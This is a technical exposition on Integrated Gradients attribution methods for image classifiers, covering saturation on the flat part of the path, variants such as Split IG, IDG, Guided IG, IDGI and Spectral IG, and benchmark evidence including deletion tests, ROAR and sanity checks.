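A single line is enough for one kind of random baseline. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) draws baselines from the line between the original baseline and the image. A gradient at position α counts only for baselines that lie before α, so averaging over the baselines multiplies that gradient by the probability of drawing a baseline before α, which is α itself if all positions are equally likely. This weight can go into an ordinary evenly spaced sum, whose error for smooth models shrinks in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. But the weight also changes what the map measures, because a gradient at α =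 0.1 counts only a tenth as much as one at the full image, and for InceptionV3 the score rises mostly in that dark part of the line.

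## Noise that more samples do not remove

An IG map computed with too few samples contains sampling error, which shrinks towards zero as the number of samples grows. But many maps still look speckled after hundreds of samples, with sizable attributions scattered over the background. Part of this speckle is present in the exact integral, so more samples can't remove it. Much of it can come from the flat stretch of the line, where the class score hardly changes but the gradients at individual pixels remain large.

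### A flat score with large gradients

Take the function

F(x₁, x₂) = min(1, 2(x₁ + x₂)) + 3(x₁ − x₂)

with image (1, 1) and black baseline (0, 0). On the line both pixels equal α, so the second term is always zero and the score is min(1, 4α). It reaches 1 at α = 0.25 and stays there.

| Part of the line | Gradient | Contribution to the attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep, α below 0.25 | (5, −1) | (1.25, −0.25) | 1 |
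| Flat, α above 0.25 | (3, −3) | (2.25, −2.25) | 0 |
| Whole line (IG) | | (3.5, −2.5) | 1 |

The flat part contributes nothing to the total, yet it supplies most of both attributions. Completeness puts no limit on such contributions.

More samples do not remove the large attributions of opposite sign. The right-endpoint sum gives (3.25, −2.75) with 8 samples and (3.48, −2.52) with 100, approaching the exact values, which are also large and opposite in sign.

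Blackening the first pixel lowers the score from 1 to −2, and blackening the second raises it to 4. F therefore depends on the contrast between the two pixels, so their attributions are not noise for this function. In a photograph, large opposite attributions on neighbouring background pixels might reflect a similar dependence, or a sensitivity that has little to do with why the network chose the label. We cannot tell which from the flatness of the score curve.

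The score is flat along the line wherever the gradient is zero or at a right angle to the line. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) defines saturation effects as cases where the gradient does not point along the path and unhelpful attributions accumulate. In a plot for one photograph in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, the slope of the score along the line is close to zero from α = 0.3 to 1, while the size of the gradient stays high. The suggested reason is that every image on the line is very close to other images with much lower and much higher scores, so the score is steep in other directions even where it is level along the line.

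Sideways gradients would mostly average out if their directions changed at random from one position to the next. But for a photograph of a house finch, the same paper finds that the gradients at α = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 tend to correlate with those at all other positions. Some of the sideways component therefore remains in the average, however many samples the user takes.

### Splitting the line where the score levels off

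Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much of a real IG map comes from the flat part. They explained the logit of the labelled class for 2,500 ImageNet validation images, using three classifiers. Their baseline was an array of zeros, which their figure shows as grey. They used a right-endpoint sum with 200 samples.

Split IG divides the path for each image at α*, the first position where the logit has covered 90% of its rise from baseline to image, and computes the integral separately on each side. The two resulting maps add up exactly to the ordinary IG map. Their sizes were compared using the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared attributions, and the measurement was repeated with the split at 95% and 99% of the rise.

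| Network | Average α* (90% split) | Norm of flat part ÷ norm of steep part, 90% split | 95% split | 99% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 2.08 | 1.57 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 1.22 | 0.76 |

On Inception-v3, the part of the line that accounts for the last 10% of the rise produces a map about two and a half times as large as the part that accounts for the first 90%. Even the part that accounts for the last 1% produces a larger map than the rest of the line. Measuring size by the sum of absolute attributions instead of squares gives nearly the same ratios. This contradicts the usual account of IG, in which the large gradients of the steep part dominate the average.

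The length of the flat part explains much of the result. On Inception-v3, the flat part covers 72% of the line, 2.6 times as much as the steep part, so the two contribute about equally per unit of length. On VGG-19, the two parts are almost equally long, but the flat part's contribution has 1.7 times the norm of the steep part's. Miglani and colleagues plotted the size of the gradient for one image and found that it spikes where the logit rises, then stays lower but well above zero for a long stretch.

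The two parts also highlight different pixels. The table gives their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern and near 0 for unrelated ones.

| Network | Steep and flat | Steep and full IG | Flat and full IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The last two columns add little information beyond the norms, although Miglani and colleagues read them as further evidence that the flat part dominates. If one map is 2.5 times as large as another and their cosine is 0.26, their sum has a cosine of about 0.94 with the larger map and 0.56 with the smaller one. The new information is in the first column. An IG map of Inception-v3 mixes two rather different patterns, and a user sees mainly the one from the flat part.

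Some of the flat part's size may be sampling error. A ReLU network's gradient can jump many times between neighbouring positions, and Miglani and colleagues did not vary the number of samples. Repeating the measurement with several times as many samples, or with exact attributions on a small network, would show how much of the norm remains.

### What keeping only the steep part gains and loses

To judge which part is more faithful to the network, Miglani and colleagues set pixels to zero in steps of 10%, once starting with the highest attributions and once with the lowest. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so a larger area between the two curves is better. To measure stability, they added random changes of up to 0.05 to the normalised pixel values, about 1% of the brightness range under the usual preparation, and recorded the largest relative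 change in the map over ten tries; a smaller change is better.

| Network | Area: steep | Area: flat | Area: full IG | Instability: steep | Instability: flat | Instability: full IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.249 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.146 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.081 | 0.128 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Dropping the flat part increases the area by 11% to 17% and reduces the instability by 5% to 16% in every row. These gains are modest, and the steep part's map still changes by more than half its own size under changes that a viewer would hardly notice. The flat part also contains some signal, because on its own it reaches about 60% of full IG's area.

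Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, later tested the steep part of the path with a black baseline and 50 samples. On ResNet101, using this part raised the insertion score from 0.498 to 0.535 and lowered the deletion score from 0.181 to 0.148, so the advantage does not depend on the grey baseline.

The steep part's attributions add up to only 90% of the score change. In the toy function, the 90% point lies at α = 0.225, and the steep part's attributions are (1.125, −0.225), which sum to 0.9. Dividing them by 0.9 would restore the total. The split also breaks linearity, because α* depends on the network, and a weighted sum of two networks generally levels off at a different point from either one.

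Split IG explains a different image from the original, which matters more than the missing 10%. Substituting α = α*·t in the integral shows that the steep part is exactly the ordinary IG map of the interpolated image at α*. For Inception-v3, that image has on average 28% of the original's contrast. The user therefore has to assume that the network recognises the original in the same way as this faded copy.

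Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the score and the size of the gradient along the line before trusting a map. If the gradients stay large after the score has levelled off, they suggest comparing the full map with one from only the part where the score changes steeply. Both plots take little extra computation, since the program computes the scores and gradients anyway.

### How the explained score changes the weight of the flat part

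The softmax factor p(1 − p) scales down every pixel of a plain gradient map equally, but it changes along the line that IG averages over, so it affects how much each point on the line contributes to the average. If the softmax score at the end of the line is close to 1, the gradients there contribute very little.

Suppose a two-class classifier's log-odds for the target class rise steadily from −5 at the baseline to their final value at α = 0.25 and then stay level. Suppose also that the sideways gradient of the log-odds is constant along the line. The table shows the weight of the flat part divided by the weight of the steep part.

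| Score explained | Final softmax score 0.99 | Final softmax score 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 3 | 3 |
| Softmax score | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| Logarithm of the softmax score | 0.06 | 1.0 |

Without the softmax, the flat part of the line counts three times as much as the steep part because it is three times as long. The softmax reduces the flat part's weight to less than a third of the steep part's for the confident prediction, but increases it for the uncertain one, where p(1 − p) is still about 0.2 at the end of the line. Miglani and colleagues also conclude from the formula that the softmax can reduce saturated gradients when the score approaches 1 but does not solve the problem in general.

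Lerma and Lucas recommend softmax scores for IG and suggest the logarithm of the softmax score as an alternative. Its factor is 1 − p, which is close to 1 near the baseline and small at the end of the path. Their preliminary trials, mainly with two Grad-CAM-type methods, showed few noticeable differences from the softmax score, but the table suggests that IG could respond more strongly.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), however, reports that methods that integrate gradients do better with logits than with probabilities, and that logits also help them locate the relevant region. Muting the flat part with a softmax evidently does not guarantee a better map. Logits may do better because the softmax concentrates the integral on a short stretch of the line, which increases the sampling error for a fixed number of samples.

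### Integrated Decision Gradients

Split IG gives every gradient a weight of 1 or 0. Walker and colleagues replace this with a gradual weight, the slope g′(α) of the score along the line:

IDG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) × g′(α) dα.

Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG) weights each gradient by g′, the slope of the score with respect to α, so gradients contribute nothing where the score is level. Walker and colleagues make this property an axiom, which ordinary IG violates. Where the score is rising, the slope times a small step in α equals a small step in the score, so IDG in effect collects gradients over equal steps of the score instead of equal steps of brightness.

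In the toy function, g′ is 4 on the steep part and 0 on the flat part. IDG gives 0.25 × 4 × (5, −1) = (5, −1), whose entries sum to 4 although the score rises by only 1. In general, IDG's attributions add up to the integral of g′(α)².

IDG can violate completeness and linearity even when the score never decreases, although Walker and colleagues argue that it keeps IG's axioms in that case. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) never decreases. At x = 2 with baseline 0, its slope along the first half of the line is 2, and IDG gives x an attribution of 2 instead of the 1 that completeness requires. Doubling the function multiplies the attribution by four, which violates linearity. A user can therefore read an IDG map as a ranking of pixels but not as shares of the score.

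The weight also reverses the sign of contributions on any part of the line where the score falls. There g′ is negative, so a pixel that pulls the score down gets a positive contribution. Using the absolute value of g′ would preserve the sign, but the attributions would still not add up to the score change.

IDG needs samples where the score rises, so Walker and colleagues first run the network forwards at 50 evenly spaced positions, then distribute 50 gradient samples in proportion to how much the score rises in each interval. In their example, 31 of the 50 samples fall below α = 0.2. They report that the result looks as good as IDG with 600 evenly spaced samples.

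To separate the effect of the weights from that of the positions, they tested both on ResNet101:

| Method | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| IG, even spacing | 0.513 | 0.167 |
| IG, adaptive positions | 0.532 | 0.146 |
| IDG, even spacing | 0.546 | 0.135 |
| IDG, adaptive positions | 0.586 | 0.110 |

Better sample positions alone account for about a quarter of the total improvement in insertion and just over a third in deletion. Part of that improvement may not come from lower sampling error. The rule rounds the number of samples in each interval, so an interval with less than 1% of the rise gets none, and IG with adaptive positions also leaves out much of the flat part. Changing the weights without moving the samples helps more, as one would expect if the exact integral contains the noise.

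### Guided IG

Guided IG keeps equal weights and changes the path. Its goal is a path from baseline to image with the smallest possible value of

Σ_i ∫₀¹ |∂F/∂x_i (γ(α)) × γ_i′(α)| dα.

Completeness fixes the signed total, so a small absolute total means that little attribution cancels. Finding the best path would require knowing the score of every possible image, so the method chooses each step greedily:

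1. Compute the gradient at the current image, starting from the baseline.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives.
3. Move only those pixels towards their final values, and add each one's derivative times its movement to its attribution.
4. Repeat until the whole image has appeared.

Pixels with large derivatives move later, when their derivatives may be smaller. In the toy function, the gradient at the baseline is (5, −1), so the second pixel moves first. Once it reaches 0.5, the first term of F is at its maximum and the gradient is (3, −3) for the rest of the path. The attributions are (3, −2). Their absolute values add up to 5, the minimum for any path on which neither pixel reverses direction, compared with 6 for IG.

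The path still ends at the original image, so completeness holds. But the intermediate images contain some pixels at their final values next to others that are still black, and they may be less like the network's training images than a dimmed photograph is. Anchors, which are points on the straight line that the path must pass through, limit this problem. With 20 anchors, the method runs separately on 21 short segments. More anchors keep the path closer to ordinary IG but may force it back through the regions it was meant to avoid.

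Unlike with IG, a program cannot process the samples for one image in parallel, because each step depends on the gradient from the previous one. It can only process separate images in parallel.

Zhuo and Ge point out that Guided IG's path always keeps each pixel between its baseline value and its value in the image. Their method, IG², starts from the image and repeatedly changes it so that the response of the network's second-to-last layer moves closer to its response to a reference image of another class. The successive images form the path, and the last one is the baseline. The path leaves the flat region quickly because each step follows a steep gradient. The resulting map also measures something different, since it compares the image with an altered version of itself. The procedure closely resembles the search for adversarial images, which fool a network through small, carefully chosen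 changes, but IG² does not keep the changes small.

### IDGI

In *IDGI*, Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023) keep the same path but change how they assign credit at each step. They split the step from one interpolated image to the next into a component along the gradient and one perpendicular to it. To a first approximation, the perpendicular component does not change the score, so they call it the noise direction and discard it.

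If d is the change in the score over a step and g is the gradient at its start, pixel i receives

d × g_i² / (g₁² + g₂² + … + g_n²).

The shares in each step add up to d, so the attributions always add up to the full score change. On the flat part, d is zero, so nothing is added. In the toy function, the gradient on the steep part is (5, −1), and IDGI gives (25/26, 1/26), or about (0.96, 0.04).

The second attribution is positive even though brightening the second pixel lowers the score. Squaring removes the sign, so all pixels in a step get credit with the same sign, and the map cannot show which pixels count against the class. The formula also no longer includes the pixel's own change from the baseline, so a black pixel can receive credit against a black baseline. Some users will welcome this, but the credit is for a change that never happens on the path.

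With IDGI, the completeness gap also can't show whether there are enough samples. Each step distributes the measured score change d, so the gap is zero even with a single step. The map may still be inaccurate, as Singhi and Kumari show, because the formula assumes that the score is nearly linear over a distance of d divided by the length of the gradient. If the gradient is small at the start of a step and the score then rises steeply, this distance is long and the assumption fails. More samples make d smaller, which fits their finding that IDGI's scores depend much more on the number of samples than IG's do. A user therefore has to compare maps made with different numbers of samples.

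Yang and colleagues reported that IDGI improved results on all eleven classifiers they tried. Singhi and Kumari repeated the study on ten and mostly confirmed the gains. One exception was ResNet152V2, where IDGI slightly lowered two of IG's scores in tests that gradually reveal a blurred image. Every network with an exception has residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, but nobody has shown that these are the cause.

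Singhi and Kumari also found that IDGI maps change far less than IG maps when the image is JPEG-compressed. They measured the mean squared difference between maps, which grows with the size of the attributions. This favors IDGI, whose attributions are small, over IG, which has large positive and negative ones. Dividing by the magnitude of the map, as Miglani and colleagues did, would make the comparison fairer.

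### Spectral IG

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (May 2026) changes the path without using the network, because a straight line introduces fine texture and large shapes at the same rate. Networks are sensitive to fine patterns, so these may produce erratic gradients before the object is recognisable.

For each colour channel, Spectral IG uses the singular value decomposition to write the difference between image and baseline as a sum of simple patterns, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row. The singular value σ_i measures the strength of pattern i. Strong patterns usually capture large shapes and weak ones capture detail.

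Each pattern fades in linearly over its own stretch of the path, from s_i to s_i + ω, where

s_i = (1 − ω)(1 − σ_i/σ₁).

With the recommended ω = 0.4, the strongest pattern fades in between 0 and 0.4 along the path, a pattern half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the weakest between about 0.6 and 1. With ω = 1, all patterns grow together and the path is the same straight line that IG uses. The method knows all the images on the path in advance, so the only computation it adds to IG is the decomposition. With 200 samples, it took 1.21 seconds per image, compared with 1.05 for IG.

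Pixel values change unevenly along this path. Consider a two-by-two image with a black baseline, where the bottom right pixel is black and the other three are white. As the strongest pattern fades in, the black pixel brightens to about 0.41 before returning to 0, and the top left pixel reaches about 1.16, brighter than white. Spectral IG can therefore assign attribution to black pixels that get none from ordinary IG, but some images on its path have pixel values outside the valid range.

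The decomposition is optimal only in that, for a given number of patterns, the strongest ones reproduce the difference with the smallest squared error. The paper acknowledges that this does not make the attributions faithful to the network. It also reports a trial on text, where the method approached IG's results only when ω was large. The order of the patterns seems to help because of how photographs are structured, so it may help less with images where the evidence is in fine texture.

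*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) introduces another variant, Reveal-IG, which smooths the score itself. It replaces the network's response to a single image with its expected response over a distribution of images, and integrates that along the path. This could reduce sideways gradients that fluctuate between nearby images, but not ones that all those images share.

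### Path-Sampled IG favours the flat part

*Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* (Kamalov, Al Falasi and Thabtah, 2025) generalised IG by multiplying the gradient at each position α on the line by a freely chosen weight. Path-Sampled IG (April 2026), which draws its baselines from the line, is a special case. When it draws them uniformly, the weight is α.

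Kamalov and colleagues present weighting by α as a noise filter because it dampens gradients near the baseline, but Miglani and colleagues found that the noisier gradients are near the input. In the toy function, the weighting shrinks the steep part to (0.16, −0.03) and the flat part only to (1.41, −1.41), so the flat part's norm rises from 2.5 to 12.5 times the steep part's.

Choosing different baselines along the line cannot reverse this, because the weight at α is the probability of drawing a baseline before α, which never decreases as α grows. The more general weighted method allows a decreasing weight. With a weight of 1 − α, the ratio in the toy function falls to about 1.1.

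The claim of lower noise rests on a theorem. It models each pixel's gradient as a smooth signal plus white noise, meaning noise of equal strength everywhere on the line and independent from one position to the next. Weighting by α then multiplies the variance of the attribution by

∫₀¹ α² dα = 1/3.

The calculation is correct, but it leaves out the effect on the signal. If the signal is constant along the line, the weight halves it but reduces the typical size of the noise only to 1/√3 of its original value, or about 0.58, so the noise grows by 15% relative to the signal. Halving every IG attribution would cut the variance to a quarter and leave the map's pattern unchanged.

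Kamalov and colleagues checked the theorem on three functions of three variables, one linear, one quadratic and one S-shaped. They added independent noise to the gradients and repeated the calculation 1,000 times. The variance fell to between 0.334 and 0.339 times that of IG, as predicted. Because they added the noise themselves, the test confirms the arithmetic but does not show that a classifier's gradients behave this way.

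More samples would also remove the noise in that experiment. IG's variance was about 0.01, as expected for an average of 100 independent draws with variance 1, and 10,000 draws would reduce it to 0.0001. The correlated gradients in *Guided Integrated Gradients* do not average out like this.

### What a new path cannot change

The toy function separates the methods that change the path from those that change the weights or the division of credit.

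| Method | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| IG | (3.5, −2.5) | 1 |
| Split IG, steep part only | (1.125, −0.225) | 0.9 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | (5, −1) | 4 |
| Guided IG | (3, −2) | 1 |
| IDGI | (0.96, 0.04) | 1 |
| Spectral IG | (3.5, −2.5) | 1 |
| Path-Sampled IG, uniform | (1.56, −1.44) | 0.125 |

Spectral IG agrees with IG because a picture with a single row of pixels has only one pattern per channel, which makes Spectral IG's path the straight line. Guided IG takes a different path but keeps the large opposite attributions. The term 3(x₁ − x₂) has the same gradient everywhere, so it contributes exactly (3, −3) on every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Changing the path can remove only sideways gradients that occur only near the straight line.

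Split IG, IDG and IDGI suppress the term's contribution on the flat part, whatever the source of its gradient, and all three give up linearity to do so. For this function, they hide a real dependence, since blackening either pixel changes the score by 3. In a trained classifier, nobody can identify such a term from the formula, so a cleaner map may mean that a method has removed either noise or evidence the network uses.

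## Tests of the maps against plain gradients

It is hard to tell by eye whether a cleaner map has lost noise or evidence, so researchers alter the image and measure how the network's output changes. IG with a black baseline has a mixed record in these tests. It beat plain gradients in its developers' tests in 2016. In a larger benchmark from November 2026, it did worse than gradient times input on the two most common measures, while IG with noise baselines did much better than either method.

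### Measuring without an answer key

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we knew which pixels mattered to a network, we would not need to estimate their importance. Since we don't know, tests compare the map with something else that should be related to importance.

Deletion tests replace an image's pixels with a neutral colour, starting with the highest attributions, and record the network's softmax score for the class as pixels are removed. The deletion score is the area under this curve, with the fraction of removed pixels running from 0 to 1. If the softmax score stays at 0.9 until 10% of the pixels are gone and then drops to zero, the area is 0.09. A low area means that the softmax score depends on the pixels with the highest attributions. Insertion tests start from a blank image and add the pixels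 in the same order, so a high area is good.

Localisation tests compare the map with a hand-drawn outline of the object. The simplest is the pointing game, which checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside the outline. Class-sensitivity tests compute one map for the correct class and another for a different class, then measure how similar they are. If the maps are nearly identical, they can't explain why the network predicted one class over the other.

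All of these comparisons can mislead. A picture with 30% of its pixels greyed out is unlike anything in the training data, so its score may fall for that reason alone. A network may also rely on an object's surroundings, in which case an accurate map should highlight pixels outside the object's outline. A map that only traces the edges in a photograph can do well at localisation without using the network.

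### The 2016 tests

Sundararajan and colleagues compared IG with plain gradients on GoogLeNet. In the first test, they blacked out the 5,000 pixels that each method ranked highest, 10% of the image, in 50 steps of 100 pixels. After each step, they calculated the average drop in score up to that point. Over 150 randomly chosen images, IG's top pixels caused a larger drop than those chosen by plain gradients.

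In the second test, they measured how much of each map's total attribution fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object. They used 100 ImageNet photographs whose boxes covered less than two thirds of the picture and where blacking out the boxed area lowered the score significantly. IG's share inside the box was 8.4 percentage points higher on average than that of plain gradients. It was higher for 82 of the 100 photographs, which would almost never happen by chance if neither method had an advantage.

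Sundararajan and colleagues themselves raised the problems of unnatural pictures and informative surroundings. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, IG also highlighted the leaf. They spent a lot of time looking at maps, which they admitted was subjective and open to cherry-picking. A year later, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gave these problems as the reason for relying on axioms.

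The pixel test also favours IG because it blacked out pixels and IG's baseline was black, which the paper does not discuss. Blacking out a pixel that is already black changes nothing, and IG ranks such pixels last because they match its baseline. The plain gradient is not weighted by pixel value, so many of the 5,000 pixels it selects can be dark. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value would fix this without any averaging, but neither test included gradient times input. The results therefore don't show how much of IG's advantage came from averaging.

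### The benchmark of November 2026

Kavak and Wachinger tested 15 methods, including gradient times input. They used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, 1,480 of cats and dogs from Oxford-IIIT Pet and 1,020 of flowers from Oxford Flowers-102, all of which the networks classified correctly. They used two networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer PVT-v2-B2, giving six combinations of dataset and network. Most IG variants used about 100 samples per line.

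Five of the nine measures test faithfulness, meaning how well the maps agree with the network's behaviour. Two of these are deletion and insertion. A third, faithfulness correlation, uses 100 random groups of 7,526 colour values, each about 5% of the image. The other two correlate attributions with score changes across 48 groups of values sorted by attribution. Of the remaining four measures, three test localisation on the two datasets with outlines, and one tests class sensitivity.

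The table gives averages over the combinations for five of the nine measures. Lower values are better for deletion and class similarity, and higher values are better for the rest.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Faithfulness correlation | Pointing game | Class similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, with sign | 0.254 | 0.244 | −0.008 | 0.678 | 0.484 |
| Plain gradient, absolute value | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.006 | 0.670 | 0.562 |
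| Gradient times input | 0.199 | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.690 | 0.620 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.709 | 0.612 |
| Guided IG | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.062 | 0.820 | 0.612 |
| Blur IG | 0.203 | 0.302 | 0.020 | 0.840 | 0.530 |
| Expected gradients, training images | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.056 | 0.774 | 0.478 |
| IG, one Gaussian baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 0.806 | 0.527 |
| IG, 16 Gaussian baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.851 | 0.400 |

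Black-baseline IG does not clearly beat even the plain gradient. It scores between the two versions of the plain gradient on deletion and insertion, and its maps for different classes resemble each other more than the plain gradient's do. It does slightly better on the pointing game and faithfulness correlation. Gradient times input, which needs only one gradient, beats black-baseline IG on deletion in all six combinations and on insertion in four.

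The best method overall, which Kavak and Wachinger call Expected Gaussian IG, averages the maps from 16 noise baselines. It came first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two. Its deletion score is about a third of black-baseline IG's, and its insertion score is 65% higher. It takes 16 times as many gradients, but a single noise baseline gives most of the improvement in deletion with about as much computation as a black one. Better sample placement and dropping the flat part of the line brought much smaller gains in comparable tests.

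Guided backpropagation shows why one measure is not enough. On ResNet-50, the only network it was tested on, it scored 0.837 in the pointing game, well above black-baseline IG's average, and it would probably have done well in the 2016 box test too. But its maps barely changed with the class (its class similarity was 0.980), and its faithfulness correlation was about zero.

### Does the grey filling favour grey baselines?

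Kavak and Wachinger filled removed pixels with the average colour of the training images so that the filling would not match the black baseline. On their scale, which runs from −1 (black) to 1 (white), the ImageNet average is about −0.03 for red, −0.09 for green and −0.19 for blue, which is close to mid-grey (0). The Gaussian baselines are also centred on mid-grey, so the filling may favour them just as the black filling favoured IG in 2016.

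A linear model shows how this could happen. If pixel i has weight w_i, replacing its value x_i with a filling c lowers the score by

w_i(x_i − c).

IG with baseline b gives the pixel an attribution of w_i(x_i − b). When b equals c, the attributions are exactly the drops that the test measures. For example, take two pixels with weights 3 and 1 and values 0.1 and 0.9:

| | First pixel | Second pixel |
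|---|---|---|
| Drop when filled with mid-grey | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| IG, mid-grey baseline | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Drop when filled with black | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| IG, black baseline | 3.3 | 1.9 |

In a deletion test, black-baseline IG ranks the wrong pixel first for removal when deleted pixels are filled with grey, as does grey-baseline IG when they are filled with black. Each map correctly describes the effect of moving the pixels to its own baseline, so neither is wrong about the model.

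This also makes the success of gradient times input harder to interpret. Mid-grey is 0 on this scale, so gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from grey. It therefore differs from black-baseline IG in its baseline as well as in not averaging. Comparing it with IG using one Gaussian baseline is fairer, since both are centred on grey. IG scores better on both deletion (0.127 against 0.199) and insertion (0.347 against 0.293), which suggests that averaging helps, although the noise in the baseline could also contribute.

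The filling can't explain the whole advantage of Gaussian baselines over black, because Gaussian baselines also do better in the localisation and class-sensitivity tests, which involve no filling. But deletion and insertion probably overstate the difference. None of the 15 methods was ordinary IG with a plain mid-grey baseline, so we can't tell whether the noise itself is useful or only its average colour. Repeating deletion and insertion with black, white and blurred fillings would show how much the rankings depend on the filling.

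### Baseline or path?

Several recent methods replace IG's straight line with a path that a generative model produces. This changes two things at once, because the path starts from a noise image that the generator computes from the photograph, and it may then curve on its way back. Kavak and Wachinger separated the effects by simplifying the generated path in steps, for both a diffusion model and the generator PixelDiT:

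1. Keep both endpoints but join them with a straight line.
2. Shuffle the starting noise images among the photographs, so that each photograph gets one computed from another.
3. Drop the generator and start from fresh Gaussian noise.

The table shows in how many of the 48 combinations of dataset, network and measure the simpler version was significantly better, not detectably different, or significantly worse.

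| Comparison | Diffusion model | PixelDiT |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line against generated path | 33 / 12 / 3 | 10 / 25 / 13 |
| Shuffled against own noise, both on straight lines | 17 / 28 / 3 | 16 / 28 / 4 |
| Fresh Gaussian noise on a straight line against the full generated path | 40 / 8 / 0 | 23 / 20 / 5 |

Shuffling the starting images, which breaks the link between each photograph and its baseline, improved the deletion score for both generators in all six combinations of dataset and network. Kavak and Wachinger conclude that generated curved paths are unnecessary and that the benefit came from using a noise baseline instead of a black one. How deleted pixels are filled is less of a concern here, because every version starts from noise.

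The conclusion is stronger for the diffusion model than for PixelDiT, whose curved path beat the straight line on one of the faithfulness measures in all six combinations. The benchmark also does not test the main experimental claim of Zhang and colleagues, who proposed such paths. They reported that a refined version of their generator gives more similar maps when retrained from a different random start. They claimed only competitive deletion scores and said they were not trying to show that their paths are better in general. Kavak and Wachinger also did not test methods whose paths run through a generator's compressed inner representation of images.

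### Replacing the weights with random numbers

An explanation of a network should change when the network does. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps change when random weights replace the learned ones. They reported that the maps for the random network looked similar to the originals and ranked the pixels similarly.

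Two of IG's developers, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), objected in *A Note about* that the finding for IG came from two choices in the analysis. It compared absolute values, which hides changes of sign, and it included pixels that match the baseline. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical picture from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are black, and IG with a black baseline gives them zero for any network. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation, a measure of how similarly two maps order the pixels. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half the entries in each are set to zero in the same places.

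When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation between the maps of the trained and random networks fell to zero. When they used absolute values but left out the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4. Two maps made by multiplying the same digit by different random numbers have a similar correlation, about 0.42. The remaining similarity therefore comes from the factor x_i − x′_i, which is the same for both networks.

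Later that year, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) published a larger study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which reported results both with and without signs. They randomised the weights of Inception v3 in 17 stages, from the output down to the first layers. When the IG maps were displayed as absolute values, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages. When the maps kept their signs, their correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The plain gradient passed the test, while the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed at any stage.

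They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about what a zero or a seven looks like. Its IG maps had different signs from those of a properly trained network, but still showed the shape of the digit. A viewer could easily mistake them for sensible explanations.

The two groups mostly agree on the facts. IG's attributions depend on the network, but a heatmap of their absolute values mixes that information with a copy of the photograph. Sundararajan and Taly accepted that the display of attributions needed more work. Showing positive and negative attributions in different colours and comparing the map with one from a randomised network both help.

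*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also attributes IG's failure on images to multiplication by the input, and disputes that IG necessarily acts as an edge detector. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the task, so a method's failure on one dataset does not mean it will fail on others. In pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object and gave clearly different maps for a random network.

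### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to address the problem of unnatural pictures in deletion tests. It replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. Because the new network was trained on images with the same filling, a drop in its accuracy should reflect lost information, and a better map causes a larger drop.

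On ImageNet, ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a retrained network still reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet, a food dataset and a bird dataset, training five networks for each level of pixel removal. IG, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Averaging IG maps over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help, but averaging the squares of those maps or taking their variance worked far better than random. IG maps thus contain information about which pixels matter, even though the ranking from a single map fails this test.

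The IG maps in these tests used a black baseline and only 25 samples, but more samples would probably have changed the pixel ranking just slightly.

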